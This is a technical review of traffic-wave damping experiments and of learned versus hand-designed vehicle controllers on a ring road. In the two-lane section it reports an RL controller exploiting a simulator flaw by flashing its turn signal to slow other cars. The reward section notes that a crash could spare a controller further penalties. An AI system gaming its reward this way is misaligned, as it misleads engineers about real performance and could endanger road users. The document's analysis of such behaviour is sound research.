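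The right set speed therefore lies in a narrow range, and the formula does not help find it. Stern and colleagues suggest that automated vehicles further ahead could provide it by sharing their average speeds, but in the Arizona trial a person supplied it.

### The trained driver and the PI controller

The trained driver was Matt Bunting, a member of the research team, and the slides call this test "Robot Matt." An observer calculated the average speed of the previous lap, and the team told Bunting by radio to hold 14 mph (6.3 m/s) and later 16 mph (7.2 m/s), unless he had to go slower for safety. The waves weakened at 14 mph and were weaker still at 16 mph. They returned almost to full strength when he went back to closing gaps like the other drivers.

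A driver with a speedometer and a radio achieved a good part of the improvement. This suggests that a well-chosen steady speed matters more than the details of FollowerStopper's formula, although the driver was far less precise than the controller. The waves in this run started out weaker, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

The PI controller ran without help from an observer. It removed the first wave, but after about 320 seconds a human driver started another. Delle Monache and colleagues report that the controlled car only partly damped this second wave when it first arrived, but eliminated it on the next pass. They conclude that a single automated car may not always be enough.

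The PI controller's throughput was probably lower because the controller averages its own past speed. Throughput did not rise at first in the other two runs either. With FollowerStopper at 6.5 m/s, it was 2.6% lower than with waves, and with the trained driver at 14 mph, it was practically unchanged. In both runs, it rose only after somebody raised the set speed. The PI controller could raise its set speed only through its small catch-up term.

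### Which fuel figure is right?

Documents differ on how much fuel the same FollowerStopper run saved. The 2017 preprint by Stern and colleagues and the slides from that year give 42.5%, while the 2018 journal version and a project poster by Haulcy, Hamilton and colleagues give 39.8%. The 39.8% figure matches the published measurements, in which fuel consumption fell from 24.1 to 14.5 litres per 100 km.

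The fuel figure for the PI controller changed more, from 28.1% in the preprint to 21.1% in the published paper. The speed, braking and throughput results are the same in both versions.

### How strong is the evidence?

The best FollowerStopper period lasted 55 seconds, or about one and a half laps, and the team picked it after seeing the results. Averaging over the whole time the controller was on gives smaller improvements:

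| Change from the period with waves | Best period | Whole period of control |
|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper, throughput | +14.1% | +4.8% |
| FollowerStopper, fuel per km | −39.8% | −32% |
| Trained driver, throughput | +9.8% | +5.0% |
| Trained driver, fuel per km | −21.2% | −20% |

The longer window slightly understates FollowerStopper's performance because it includes the deliberate test at 8.0 m/s. The trained driver's throughput gain was still just as large.

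The choice of baseline matters even more for throughput. After the team switched off FollowerStopper, human drivers achieved 2,133 vehicles an hour, slightly more than in the best period under its control. Compared with this later period, FollowerStopper reduced throughput by 2% and fuel use by only 9%. That comparison favours the human drivers, because they took over fairly smooth traffic and the new wave needed time to grow. They may also have improved with practice.

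Under FollowerStopper, speeds were more even and hard braking was much rarer than in either baseline. The evidence that it smooths traffic is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increases throughput.

The PI controller also looks weaker when compared with traffic before the first strong wave in that run. Throughput was then 2,160 vehicles an hour, 26% higher than under the controller. The controller removed most of the variation in speed but did not restore the throughput lost to the wave.

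Stern and colleagues report only one run for each controller, so we can't calculate how much the results would vary by chance. Waves always came before control, and FollowerStopper's set speed rose in steps before it came down, so practice or tiredness could have mixed with the controller's effects. The two algorithms can't be ranked from these runs either, because the runs differed in the number of cars, the strength of the waves and the help from an observer.

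The slides mention 20 runs in total, while the trial paper reports three and its companion paper on human driving reports eight. If the other nine included failed attempts at control, the published results would make the controllers look better than they were.

The companion paper, by Fangyu Wu and colleagues, provides some repetition. In two of its runs, a driver switched to holding a set speed after waves had formed. In the first, at 14 mph, the average speed of the traffic rose by 10% and the variation in speed fell by about half. In the second, the driver held 12 mph and then 10 mph. Variation fell by 23%, but average speed also fell by 11%, unsurprisingly, since 10 mph was slower than the traffic had been going.

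A third run showed that one car can make traffic worse. Traffic was moving faster than the team wanted, so they told the driver of the test car to slow everyone down. This doubled the variation in speed, and the team ended the run early for safety. Together, these runs support the conclusion that one steadily driven car can damp waves on a ring, as long as someone chooses its speed well.

The experiment itself partly caused the waves. In the first five companion runs, the waves stayed small because some drivers left long gaps. Strong waves appeared only after the team told everyone to follow more closely.

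Two of the three waves in the trial also travelled backwards faster than highway jams, at about 9.2 m/s (33 km/h) compared with about 20 km/h on highways and in the Japanese experiments. Stern and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer cars. But those were only about a quarter longer than the cars in a later Japanese experiment, so the eager driving probably contributed too.

Having a person at the wheel matters less for the traffic results than for safety, because steering has little influence on waves in a single lane. Someone in the car could have stepped in if the controller had made a mistake, so the trial provides little evidence of how safe either controller would be without a driver.

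The US Department of Transportation's *Track testing suggests stop-and-go freeway traffic flow can be controlled* (2019) goes well beyond this evidence. Its headline links a 15% increase in throughput to freeway traffic with as few as 5% automated vehicles, but that figure is rounded up from the increase during the best 55 seconds on the ring. Stern and colleagues describe the trial as a precursor to larger experiments on real freeways.

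Neither controller in this trial was learned. Engineers wrote both formulas and chose the distances, decelerations and time windows after simulations and two-car tests. During the FollowerStopper run, a person who could see the entire ring chose the set speed. A learned controller that receives only its own speed, the gap and the relative speed does not get a set speed chosen this way. If a simulation study gives FollowerStopper the exact uniform-flow speed, a comparison with such a controller partly reflects FollowerStopper's extra information.

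## Training a learned controller on the ring

In Arizona, someone had to set FollowerStopper's speed. Training can produce a controller that finds a suitable speed using only what it senses from its own place in traffic. Wu and colleagues built Flow, software for training such controllers, and used the single-lane ring as their main test. Flow connects the traffic simulator SUMO to reinforcement-learning programs. At each step, it reads the vehicles' positions and speeds from SUMO, gives the controller its observation, and sends the controller's chosen acceleration back to SUMO.

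### Setting up the simulation

| Setting | Choice in Flow's ring experiment |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | 22, each 5 m long, one of them controlled |
| Simulated drivers | Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with random noise of about 0.2 m/s² |
| Track length in training | Between 220 and 270 m, varied from run to run |
| Time step | 0.1 s |
| Warm-up | 75 s, with the controlled vehicle driving like the others |
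| Length of a run | 300 s |
| Observation | Own speed, gap ahead, relative speed |
| Action | One acceleration |
| Reward | Mean speed of all vehicles minus a penalty on acceleration |

SUMO's developers calibrated its driver models for time steps of one second. The models behave unnaturally at shorter steps like the one used in training, so Flow lets researchers supply their own driver models.

Noise starts the wave on this ring, but Flow can also start one by bunching the cars together at the beginning or making one of them brake. In a demonstration with 22 evenly spaced cars, a different driver model and no learned controller, traffic stayed smooth until the program braked one car at 5 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, and then broke down into stop-and-go waves.

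On the 260 m ring, the longest wave doubles about every 34 seconds while it is small, so it can double only about twice during the 75-second warm-up. The controller may therefore often take over while the wave is still growing. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022) used warm-ups of up to 100 seconds in training, but up to 500 seconds in tests to let congestion build up fully.

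Anyone repeating the experiment can first run the ring without a controller, using a script included in Flow's *Built-in Traffic Scenarios*. The same documentation recommends a figure-eight track with 14 vehicles as a quick check that the training program works.

### Why the track length varies

If every training run used a 260 m track, the controller could learn to drive at a fixed 4.82 m/s, the uniform-flow speed there. It would then fail on a track of any other length. With these drivers, the uniform-flow speed is 3.0 m/s on a 220 m track and 5.3 m/s on a 270 m track, so no single speed suits the whole training range.

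The controller's observation doesn't include the track length, so a gap of 7 m could be the average gap on a long track or a brief opening on a short one. A network with memory can distinguish the two by comparing current observations with recent ones, much as the PI controller averages its own speed over 38 seconds.

A network without memory can also work on rings of different lengths, because it only has to prevent the wave and doesn't need to estimate the track length. If it keeps the same steady gap as a human driver at any given speed but damps disturbances, the ring settles at the uniform-flow speed whatever its length, because the fixed total of the gaps determines that speed.

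Varying the track length changes the traffic density but not the drivers, so it does little to prepare a controller for people who drive differently.

### Limiting what the controller can do

On a single lane the controller's only output is an acceleration. Flow then applies a fail-safe, which caps the speed so that the car could still stop if its leader braked as hard as possible:

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate) ≤ gap + leader's speed² / (2 × braking rate)

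For example, a car 6.8 m behind a leader going 4.8 m/s has a speed cap of about 5.7 m/s, assuming a delay of one second and a braking rate of 4.5 m/s².

The fail-safe applies to both hand-designed and learned controllers. Together with SUMO's own safety checks, it prevents constant crashes early in training, when the network accelerates more or less at random. The learned controller is therefore trained with a safety system correcting its actions.

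Yan and colleagues let a single controlled vehicle choose any acceleration within its limits. When several controlled vehicles shared the road, they allowed only three choices: full acceleration, full braking or neither. They found that the vehicles coordinated better this way, despite having less fine control.

### Choosing the reward

Slides by Wu, Vinitsky and colleagues (2017) show an earlier reward for the ring, based on how far speeds deviated from a target. This reward requires the engineer to know the right speed beforehand, and that speed changes with the track length. Rewarding the mean speed of all vehicles removes the need to know it.

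The acceleration penalty encourages the controlled vehicle to settle at a constant speed. Yan and colleagues trained without it, and their controller still converged to a constant speed and did about as well as Wu and colleagues' method, so the penalty is not needed to remove waves in this simulation. It may still be worth keeping for passenger comfort and fuel use, because a ride with constant small jerks can have nearly the same mean speed as a smooth one.

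Training also needs a rule for weighing present rewards against later ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, gives the standard form, in which the program maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The controller is trained to maximize reward over roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. Yan and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.9 to 0.9999, which correspond to horizons of 1 second to about 17 minutes with steps of 0.1 seconds.

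The choice of discount factor γ matters because removing a wave lowers speed at first. Suppose holding back lowers the mean speed by 0.3 m/s for 10 seconds and then raises it by 1.2 m/s for the rest of a long run. Training would favour holding back only if the controller's time horizon were at least about 6 seconds, which requires a γ of about 0.984 or more. With γ at 0.9, training would favour closing the gap at once.

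The sign of the reward can also matter. In Poudel and colleagues' EnduRL, rewards are never negative and a crash scores zero, the worst value, according to *reward redesign*, a developer's page about a similar ring project. The developer's own rewards were never positive, so a crash that ended the run could spare the controller further penalties.

### A selfish reward can work too

Yan and colleagues trained one controller to maximise the mean speed of all 22 vehicles and another to maximise only the speed of its own vehicle. Both removed the waves at every track length tested, from 230 to 270 m.

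A controlled car on a single-lane ring can go faster in the long run only if all the other cars do too, because no car can overtake. Over any period, the distances that two cars cover differ by less than one lap. In 1,000 seconds on a 260 m track, their average speeds therefore differ by less than 0.26 m/s.

The two rewards differ over periods of a few seconds, when a car can gain speed by rushing into an open gap. They also differ on roads with more than one lane, where one driver can drive fast while others are stuck. Success with a selfish reward on this ring is therefore poor evidence that cars trained with that reward would smooth ordinary traffic.

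### How policy-gradient training works

Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly according to how well its actions turned out. During training the network produces an average acceleration, and the program draws the actual acceleration at random from a range around it. The random variation lets the program compare alternatives. Training then repeats five steps:

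1. Run the simulation many times with the current network, and record each observation, acceleration and reward.
2. For each acceleration, add up the discounted rewards that followed it.
3. Compare this total with what is typical.
4. Change the network so that accelerations with better totals become more likely and those with worse totals less likely.
5. Collect new runs with the changed network.

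The basic version of this method, REINFORCE, makes the following change:

change in θ = η × sum over all steps of [∇ log π(a|o) × G]

- θ: the adjustable numbers in the network
- η: the learning rate, which sets the size of each change
- π(a|o): the probability of choosing acceleration a after observation o
- ∇: the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest
- G: the total from step 2, measured relative to the typical value

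Suppose the network's average acceleration in some situation is 0.2 m/s², the random spread is 0.5 m/s², and the program draws 0.5 m/s². For a bell-shaped distribution, the ∇ term for the average is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5² = 1.2. If the total was 2 above normal and η is 0.01, the average rises by 0.024 to 0.224 m/s². If the total was 2 below normal, the average falls by the same amount.

One such comparison gives almost no evidence of whether the acceleration helped, because the acceleration lasted only a tenth of a second and the total also depended on hundreds of later accelerations and random variation in the behavior of 21 other drivers. Only the average over a great many samples shows which choices help.

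Large updates to the network are risky because the updated network generates the next batch of data. If one unlucky update teaches the car to creep along, it will do little else in the following runs. Yan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. With TRPO, the researcher also doesn't have to tune the learning rate.

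Many programs train a second network alongside the controller to predict future reward, which makes the comparison in step 3 more precise. Yan and colleagues left out this second network because predicting the speed of the whole ring would probably require information about every vehicle. Instead, they subtracted a running average from the rewards and rescaled them.

### What six million samples amount to

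A 300-second run contains 3,000 steps, so Wu and colleagues' six million samples correspond to 2,000 runs. At 4.82 m/s, the controlled car would cover about 2,900 km in total, or about 11,000 laps of a 260 m track.

The training data are less varied than the number of samples suggests, because traffic changes very little in a tenth of a second and consecutive samples are nearly identical. The 2,000 runs are a better measure of how many different situations the controller was trained on.

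Yan and colleagues used up to 200 updates, each based on 40 to 45 runs spread evenly over the range of track lengths. If each ring run lasted the full 1,000-second training horizon they report, 200 updates would amount to about three months of simulated driving. Training took less than three hours on a machine with 48 processor cores, and repeated training produced similar behaviour and performance.

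Their network was also much larger, with three layers and 64 units in each hidden layer, and therefore had thousands of parameters. The simplest network from Flow had about thirty, so the task evidently doesn't need a large network.

### Results with one controlled vehicle

Wu and colleagues trained a network without memory and one with memory, a gated recurrent unit. Both brought traffic close to the uniform-flow speed on track lengths from 210 to 290 m, a range somewhat wider than the training range. The uniform-flow speed rises from about 2.5 to 6.2 m/s over these lengths. The team averaged ten runs for each length and measured speed over the last 100 seconds of each run.

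On the 260 m ring, the network with memory was the first to reach the uniform-flow speed of 4.82 m/s. Both networks produced smoother speeds than the two Arizona controllers. FollowerStopper stabilised traffic at 4.15 m/s, 14% below uniform-flow speed.

That figure depends on Wu and colleagues' decision to fix FollowerStopper's set speed at the highest constant value that stabilised the 260 m ring. Higher values often failed, even when they were well below 4.82 m/s, but the controller could reach a higher set speed if it started with a lower one. The expert in Arizona also raised the speed gradually, so 4.15 m/s probably understates what FollowerStopper can do when its set speed is raised in steps.

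The learned controllers also had thousands of training runs to adapt to the IDM drivers used in the test, while engineers had tuned FollowerStopper for real cars in Arizona. However, some networks that had trained with noise-free drivers still stabilised traffic when the team added noise in the test.

### The gaps that learned controllers leave

The network without memory left the largest gaps of the four controllers, and the network with memory also left larger gaps than FollowerStopper or the PI controller. Wu and colleagues warn that on a multi-lane road, other drivers could cut into such gaps. They suggest accounting for this when designing the reward.

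Judging by the speeds, these openings were probably temporary. If all the cars cruised at 4.15 m/s, each of the 21 simulated drivers would keep a gap of about 6.2 m, leaving the controlled car with about 21 m. At close to 4.82 m/s, the controlled car's gap must be close to the simulated drivers' 6.8 m. FollowerStopper should therefore have had the larger gap in steady traffic. The networks probably opened a gap while absorbing the wave and closed it later, although even a gap that lasts a few seconds gives another car time to cut in.

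### Training several controlled vehicles

Wu and colleagues also placed three to eleven controlled vehicles in a row among the 22 on a 230 m track. The controller in these experiments received information about all the vehicles, not just the gap ahead.

The traffic moved faster than the track's uniform-flow speed of 3.45 m/s. The controlled vehicles did this by following one another more closely than the simulated humans would. With eleven controlled vehicles, the speed implies that each had a gap of about 4.5 m, while a simulated human would keep about 6.4 m at that speed. The 2017 slides call the effect a "tailgating speedup".

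They then trained controllers on a two-lane, 230 m ring with 44 vehicles. Six controlled vehicles started in a row in one lane, and the human-driven cars could change lanes under SUMO's rules. Traffic averaged 3.66 m/s.

| Experiment | Share of vehicles controlled | Reported gain in mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| One lane, 3 of 22 controlled | 14% | 4% |
| One lane, 11 of 22 controlled | 50% | 27% |
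| Two lanes, 6 of 44 controlled | 14% | 6% |

The single-lane figures vary slightly between versions of the paper. One version gives speeds of 3.70 and 4.44 m/s, which would be gains of 7% and 29% over uniform flow.

None of these results matches the paper's abstract, which claims improvements over human driving of "at least 40%" with 5–10% of vehicles automated. The difference probably comes from the baseline. The two-lane gain of 6% matches the increase from 3.45 to 3.66, so it compares the controlled traffic with ideal human traffic without waves. The single-lane gains appear to use the same baseline. Compared with real stop-and-go traffic, all three gains would be larger.

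The shares of controlled vehicles, 14% and 50%, are also outside the abstract's range. The claim fits the experiments with one controlled vehicle better. On the figure-eight track, where cars queue at a crossing, one controlled vehicle among 14 (7%) made traffic about 1.5 times as fast.

One vehicle in 22 is about 5% of the traffic on the single-lane ring. A controller that removed the wave completely would raise the mean speed on Poudel and colleagues' ring by 49%, from 3.58 to 5.34 m/s, at a density near the low end of Flow's training range.

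In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Wu and colleagues report a gain of "up to 57%" with 4–7% adoption, which corresponds to one vehicle in 22 and one in 14. "At least 40%" describes the smallest gain and "up to 57%" the largest, so neither figure represents the typical effect of automating a few cars.

### A turn-signal trick on two lanes

Yan and colleagues set a harder two-lane problem, with one controlled vehicle among 44. It drove in the outer lane and was the only one that could change lanes. Each lane had its own wave, and the controlled vehicle had followers directly behind it in only one lane.

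Here the selfish and global rewards led to different behaviour. The vehicle with the selfish reward settled at a constant speed and smoothed traffic in its own lane, while the waves in the inner lane continued. The vehicle with the global reward smoothed traffic in both lanes by staying in the outer lane and repeatedly flashing its turn signal, which made cars in the inner lane slow down at useful moments.

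Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this exploits a flaw in SUMO, but add that real drivers may also slow down for someone who wants to change into their lane. The selfish controller also flashed its turn signal often but did not smooth traffic in the other lane, so the timing of the signals presumably matters.

The global controller produced the highest average speed across all 44 vehicles in almost every case, but a controller can raise the average in simulation through behavior that no engineer would allow on a road. The experimenters discovered such behavior here when they plotted every vehicle's path.

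### Turning the network into a readable rule

Yan and colleagues also tried to express what their networks had learned as simple rules. They watched videos of the trained controller at several track lengths, looked for behaviour common to all the lengths, and wrote a rule that imitated it. They then tried many values for each adjustable number in the rule and kept the best.

For the single-lane ring, the rule has one adjustable number, the target speed:

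- if the car is slower than the target, accelerate at three quarters of the maximum rate
- if it is faster than the target, brake at three quarters of the maximum rate
- if it is exactly at the target, do neither

With the best target speed for each track length, this rule performed slightly better than the network. So on this ring, nearly all the benefit comes from holding one well-chosen speed, as the trained driver in Arizona tried to do.

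The rule needs a different target speed for each track length, and the researchers had to search for each one. A single network reached the right speed at every length without being given a target, using only its own car's speed and the position and speed of the car ahead.

The result also casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from FollowerStopper's trouble with higher set speeds, that such a simple control law cannot stabilise the ring optimally. The derived rule is even simpler and performed very well. FollowerStopper may have struggled because it slows down whenever the gap falls below its outermost safety boundary, which is at least 6 m. The average gap on the 260 m ring is only 6.8 m, so even a modest wave would repeatedly force the car below its set speed.

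The derived rule has no such boundaries and ignores the car ahead. It works in the simulation because SUMO's safety checks brake the car when necessary. A car following the rule would also be unpleasant to ride in, because its speed would almost never exactly equal the target and it would switch between accelerating and braking many times a second. A version for real cars would need a tolerance around the target and a separate way to keep a safe distance.

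Similar average speeds also don't prove that the network follows the rule internally. Two controllers can reach a constant speed but respond differently to a car that brakes suddenly. A stricter test would give both controllers the same situations, including rare ones, and compare their accelerations.

A readable rule is still easier to check. Yan and colleagues tested their derived rule for a highway bottleneck with drivers who behaved differently from the ones used to tune it, and it beat uncontrolled traffic in every case. They did not publish the same test for the ring rule, whose best target speed depends directly on how closely the other drivers follow the car ahead.

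### Newer methods

Since 2025, researchers have mostly developed training methods for roads more complicated than a ring. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) trains for several goals at once in large networks, and *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) deals with cooperation between vehicles. A designer with several goals must decide how much of one to give up for another. In Flow's ring reward, the size of the acceleration penalty sets this tradeoff.

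Other methods do more of the computation while the vehicle is driving. *Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (2025) uses truncated rollout, which chooses actions by simulating their effects a limited number of steps ahead. It proves that, under its assumptions, a simple local control law reduces the remaining error at every step once traffic is close enough to the desired state. Wu and colleagues support their networks only with test runs. However, the rollout controller needs a model to simulate future traffic, and the guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

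A learned model could replace a hand-written one. The 2026 survey describes Think2Drive, a driving system that learns a compressed model of its surroundings and practises inside it. In principle, this could reduce the number of simulator runs needed for training, but the controller could also learn bad habits from errors in the learned model.

Researchers are also using machine learning to estimate traffic conditions that a controller can't measure. *Second-Order Physics-Informed Learning of Road Traffic State using Probe Vehicles* (2026) trains neural networks to reconstruct the density and speed of traffic from the records of a few vehicles. The training combines the data with traffic-flow equations to keep the estimates physically plausible. The real traffic data came from five stretches of the Arizona recordings in which the controller was off, and the team repeated the training ten times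 with different random seeds.

This method only estimates traffic, but a controller could use the estimates to detect a wave before it arrives. The data also allow a rough check on the simulated drivers. The typical distance between the fronts of stopped cars in Arizona was about 7.4 m. With cars 4.8 m long, that leaves a gap of 2.6 m, slightly more than the 2 m in the IDM example.

According to the survey, current reinforcement-learning research on mixed traffic concentrates on controlling the automated vehicle and does little to generate varied behaviour in the simulated human drivers around it.

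## Comparing learned and hand-designed controllers

In simulated traffic without unusual disturbances, one car with a learned controller can bring a 22-car ring close to uniform flow, and a well-tuned hand-designed controller can do nearly as well. Two research teams have compared both kinds under a wider range of conditions. One team found that a learned controller was the most consistent of ten controllers. In the other team's simulations, an earlier learned controller slowed traffic on the ring to less than walking pace when more than half of the cars used it.

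### Ten controllers on one ring

*The Lord of the Ring Road*, by Chou, Bagabaldo and Bayen, tests ten published controllers in Flow on the same single-lane ring. One series of simulations placed the controlled vehicles in a row and increased their number from one until they filled the ring. The other spaced them evenly among the human-driven cars and increased their number from two to eleven. Each setting had ten runs, for a total of about 3,200 simulations.

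The team measured time to stabilise, longest headway, total distance driven and fuel economy. Traffic generally improved as the share of controlled vehicles rose, although with one of the ten controllers it got worse. For most controllers, improvement did not depend on whether the controlled vehicles drove in a row or apart. The learned controller gave the most consistent improvement across all the shares and both arrangements.

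The most consistent controller may not be the best one. A controller that raises mean speed by 10% in every setting is more consistent than one that raises it by 15% to 40%, depending on the setting, but the second is better for traffic.

### The same kind of test with disturbances

In EnduRL, Poudel and colleagues also used 22 vehicles and controlled 5, 20, 40 or 60% of them. Above 5%, the controlled vehicles drove in a row. The team let traffic settle, then for six minutes applied its random disturbances, which were based on Interstate 24 data.

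The team compared its own controller with four hand-designed ones and with a learned controller rebuilt from Wu and colleagues' published settings. The follow-up paper, CARL, repeated the comparison with ten runs per setting instead of five and a different model of close following. The table gives throughput in vehicles per hour, with the EnduRL result first and the CARL result second:

| Controller | 5% controlled | 20% | 40% | 60% |
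|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 1,214 / 1,283 | 1,318 / 1,344 | 1,346 / 1,323 | 1,128 / 1,124 |
| PI with saturation | 1,260 / 1,343 | 1,296 / 1,328 | 1,284 / 1,294 | 1,324 / 1,264 |
| Bilateral control | 1,046 / 1,023 | 1,342 / 1,392 | 1,428 / 1,400 | 1,382 / 1,393 |
| Linear adaptive cruise control | 1,036 / 1,031 | 1,148 / 1,166 | 1,444 / 1,426 | 1,454 / 1,448 |
| Earlier learned controller | 1,060 / 1,048 | 654 / 791 | 338 / 456 | 280 / 556 |
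| Poudel and colleagues' efficiency controller | 1,272 / 1,242 | 1,378 / 1,336 | 1,448 / 1,430 | 1,524 / 1,473 |

With only human drivers, throughput was 986 vehicles an hour in EnduRL and 988 in CARL. The earlier learned controller did slightly better than this with one controlled car, but far worse with four or more. At a throughput of 280 vehicles an hour, the average speed was 0.9 m/s.

The exact size of the collapse is uncertain. In CARL, the standard deviation between runs was about 240 vehicles an hour at both 40% and 60%, so the apparent recovery from 456 to 556 could easily be chance.

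Tests without disturbances did not reveal this problem. At a slightly lower density, Poudel and colleagues found that the earlier learned controller stabilized traffic in 74 seconds, faster than any other controller that needed only one car. FollowerStopper took 108 seconds and the PI controller took 119. The final mean speeds were almost the same, between 5.20 and 5.33 m/s.

### Why do the two comparisons disagree?

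The choice of measures probably isn't the reason. Total distance driven on a ring rises and falls with throughput, so a collapse like this one would have shown up in Chou and colleagues' results too.

Density is also an unlikely cause. Wu and colleagues trained on tracks of 220 to 270 m, which gave densities of 81 to 100 cars per kilometre, and the disturbed tests were within that range at 85 cars per kilometre. The hand-designed controllers raised throughput on the same ring.

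A more promising explanation is that the controller learned to drive as the only controlled car and then shared the road with copies of itself. In training, the car ahead always followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In a row of copies, every car except the first follows another copy, which may slow down and recover quite differently. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chou and colleagues also kept every controller fixed as they added vehicles, and their learned controller still did well.

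The disturbances clearly matter, because the earlier learned controller achieved little once they began, even with only one controlled car and therefore no other copies of the controller. At 85 cars per kilometre, where uniform flow would give about 1,460 vehicles an hour, it achieved 16% of the possible gain over human driving, compared with 58% for the PI controller.

A half-hour test in CARL suggests why. Traffic with the earlier learned controller averaged 4.88 m/s before the disturbances and 3.35 m/s during them, a drop of 31%. Traffic with CARL's efficiency controller started slower, at 4.37 m/s, but its average speed fell by only 10%.

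If this test used the same density as the main one, the speeds before the disturbances imply that the earlier controller kept a gap of about 4 m and the efficiency controller about 15 m. A longer gap gives a car more room to absorb a sudden slowdown but leaves less road for the other cars. Training in milder traffic rewards a controller for keeping a shorter gap.

The collapse therefore most likely came from having several copies of the controller in a row and disturbing them repeatedly. Each copy may drop back when the car ahead brakes and then close the gap too slowly, so the next disturbance arrives before the row has recovered. The averages fit this explanation. At 0.9 m/s, a simulated human wants a gap of about 2.9 m. If traffic was roughly even, the 13 learned cars would have had gaps of about 9 m each, which together took up more than four fifths of the free road.

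The rebuilt controller could also differ from the one Chou and colleagues used. Poudel and colleagues checked that their version matched the original to within 1% in time to stabilise and mean speed, but the two could still react differently to hard braking.

Four sets of runs with many controlled cars would distinguish between these explanations. They would test the original controller and one retrained for driving in a row, each with and without disturbances. EnduRL reports only one of the four sets for the earlier controller.

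EnduRL reports the same wave attenuation ratio for the earlier controller, 0.47, with one, four, nine and thirteen cars. Four separate measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the team probably measured it once and reused the result. That would make the ratios less useful for comparing controllers.

### How the new controller predicts congestion

Poudel and colleagues' own controller receives the same three numbers as Wu and colleagues' controller, plus the output of a congestion predictor. The predictor is a small neural network that takes the positions and speeds of all cars within 50 m ahead, usually about four at this density. It estimates which state that stretch of traffic will be in after one second.

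The states depend on how the spacing changes from one car to the next, looking forwards:

- forming: each space is shorter than the one before
- leaving: each space is longer than the one before
- congested: all the spaces are short
- free flow: all the spaces are long, with no clear pattern

Two more labels cover an empty road and traffic with no recognisable pattern. The predictor's one-second forecasts were right 95.5% of the time on the ring. The team balanced the data between cases where the state changed and cases where it didn't, so always predicting "no change" would be right only about half the time.

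The team trained two controllers with this predictor. Their basic rewards on the ring were:

efficiency reward = 0.75 × speed term − 2 × size of acceleration

safety reward = 0.15 × speed term − 4 × size of acceleration

The speed term is four thirds of the mean speed of all vehicles. For the efficiency controller, speed counts ten times as much relative to the acceleration penalty. This controller also loses points for accelerating into congestion or braking while congestion clears.

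The safety controller loses at least one point at every step when the predictor signals that congestion is forming, even if the car holds a steady speed. This penalty encourages the controller to prevent waves, but the controller could also reduce it by staying so far back that few cars remain within the 50 m zone, since the predictor needs several cars to find a pattern.

When more than one vehicle is controlled, only the first in the row uses the single-car controller. The others use a separately trained controller that receives the positions and speeds of the whole row and is rewarded more for staying close to the front of the row. The earlier learned controller had no such followers, so the comparison at 20% and above is very uneven.

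Poudel and colleagues call their approach practical because it relies only on what each vehicle observes. That is true for a single controlled car, but in a row of 13, which is roughly 150 m long at the ring's average spacing, a car at the back would need data from well beyond its own 50 m zone, probably by radio.

### One row in the table, two controllers

EnduRL's headline results include 29% more throughput with one controlled car and a time to collision (TTC) above 4 seconds. Both figures appear in the row labelled "Ours", but the throughput figure is for the efficiency controller and the TTC figure is for the safety controller. Neither paper's main table gives the efficiency controller's TTC or the safety controller's throughput.

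Separating the two gives this picture for one controlled car among 22. The TTC figures are worst cases, averaged over runs:

| Controller | TTC in EnduRL (s) | Vehicles per hour in EnduRL | TTC in CARL (s) | Vehicles per hour in CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 1.25 | 986 | 1.82 | 988 |
| FollowerStopper | 3.52 | 1,214 | 3.99 | 1,283 |
| PI with saturation | 1.24 | 1,260 | 1.95 | 1,343 |
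| Earlier learned controller | 2.25 | 1,060 | 2.39 | 1,048 |
| New safety controller | 5.07 | not reported | 7.95 | about 1,010 |
| New efficiency controller | not reported | 1,272 | not reported | 1,242 |

The figure of about 1,010 comes from the half-hour test in CARL, where traffic with the safety controller averaged 3.31 m/s. It assumes the usual density of 85 cars per kilometre. On that basis, the safety controller raised throughput by only 2 or 3%.

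The controlled car achieved its long time to collision (TTC) by staying far behind the car ahead. Before the disturbances, traffic averaged 3.48 m/s, which implies a gap of about 34 m, or almost ten seconds at that speed.

With a single controlled car, the new efficiency controller is not clearly better than the older hand-designed ones. In EnduRL, it beat the PI controller by 12 vehicles an hour, or 1%, over five runs. If results varied between runs as much as they did in CARL, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In CARL, the PI controller was ahead by 101 vehicles an hour, about four times the standard error of the difference. FollowerStopper was also ahead, though its lead is less certain.

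FollowerStopper has the best documented combination of safety and throughput in these tests. It raised throughput by 23% in EnduRL and 30% in CARL, with a worst-case time to collision of 3.5 to 4 seconds, but it needs a suitable set speed.

The new controllers did better when many cars used them. With the efficiency controller in 60% of cars, traffic flow in EnduRL reached 1,524 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,460 for uniform human traffic. The controlled cars must have followed more closely than simulated humans would, as their reward encouraged them to. Without a time-to-collision (TTC) figure for this controller, the results don't show how much safety was lost.

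The TTC claim also needs some qualification. Linear adaptive cruise control passed 4 seconds in EnduRL too, reaching 4.42 at 40%. In CARL, the safety controller averaged 4.22 seconds at 40% with a standard deviation of 2.08, so it probably fell below 4 seconds in several of the ten runs.

### How much depends on tuning

A new controller can look good because it is compared with a weak one. Poudel and colleagues chose the settings for linear adaptive cruise control to match the speed of the simulated humans, with a time gap of 1 second and gains of 0.3 and 0.4. The condition given earlier for not amplifying ripples requires a value of at least 2, and these settings give 1.1. Lengthening the time gap to 1.6 seconds would meet the condition, but the cars would take up more road. The poor results with one or four such cars are therefore little evidence of what this type of controller can do.

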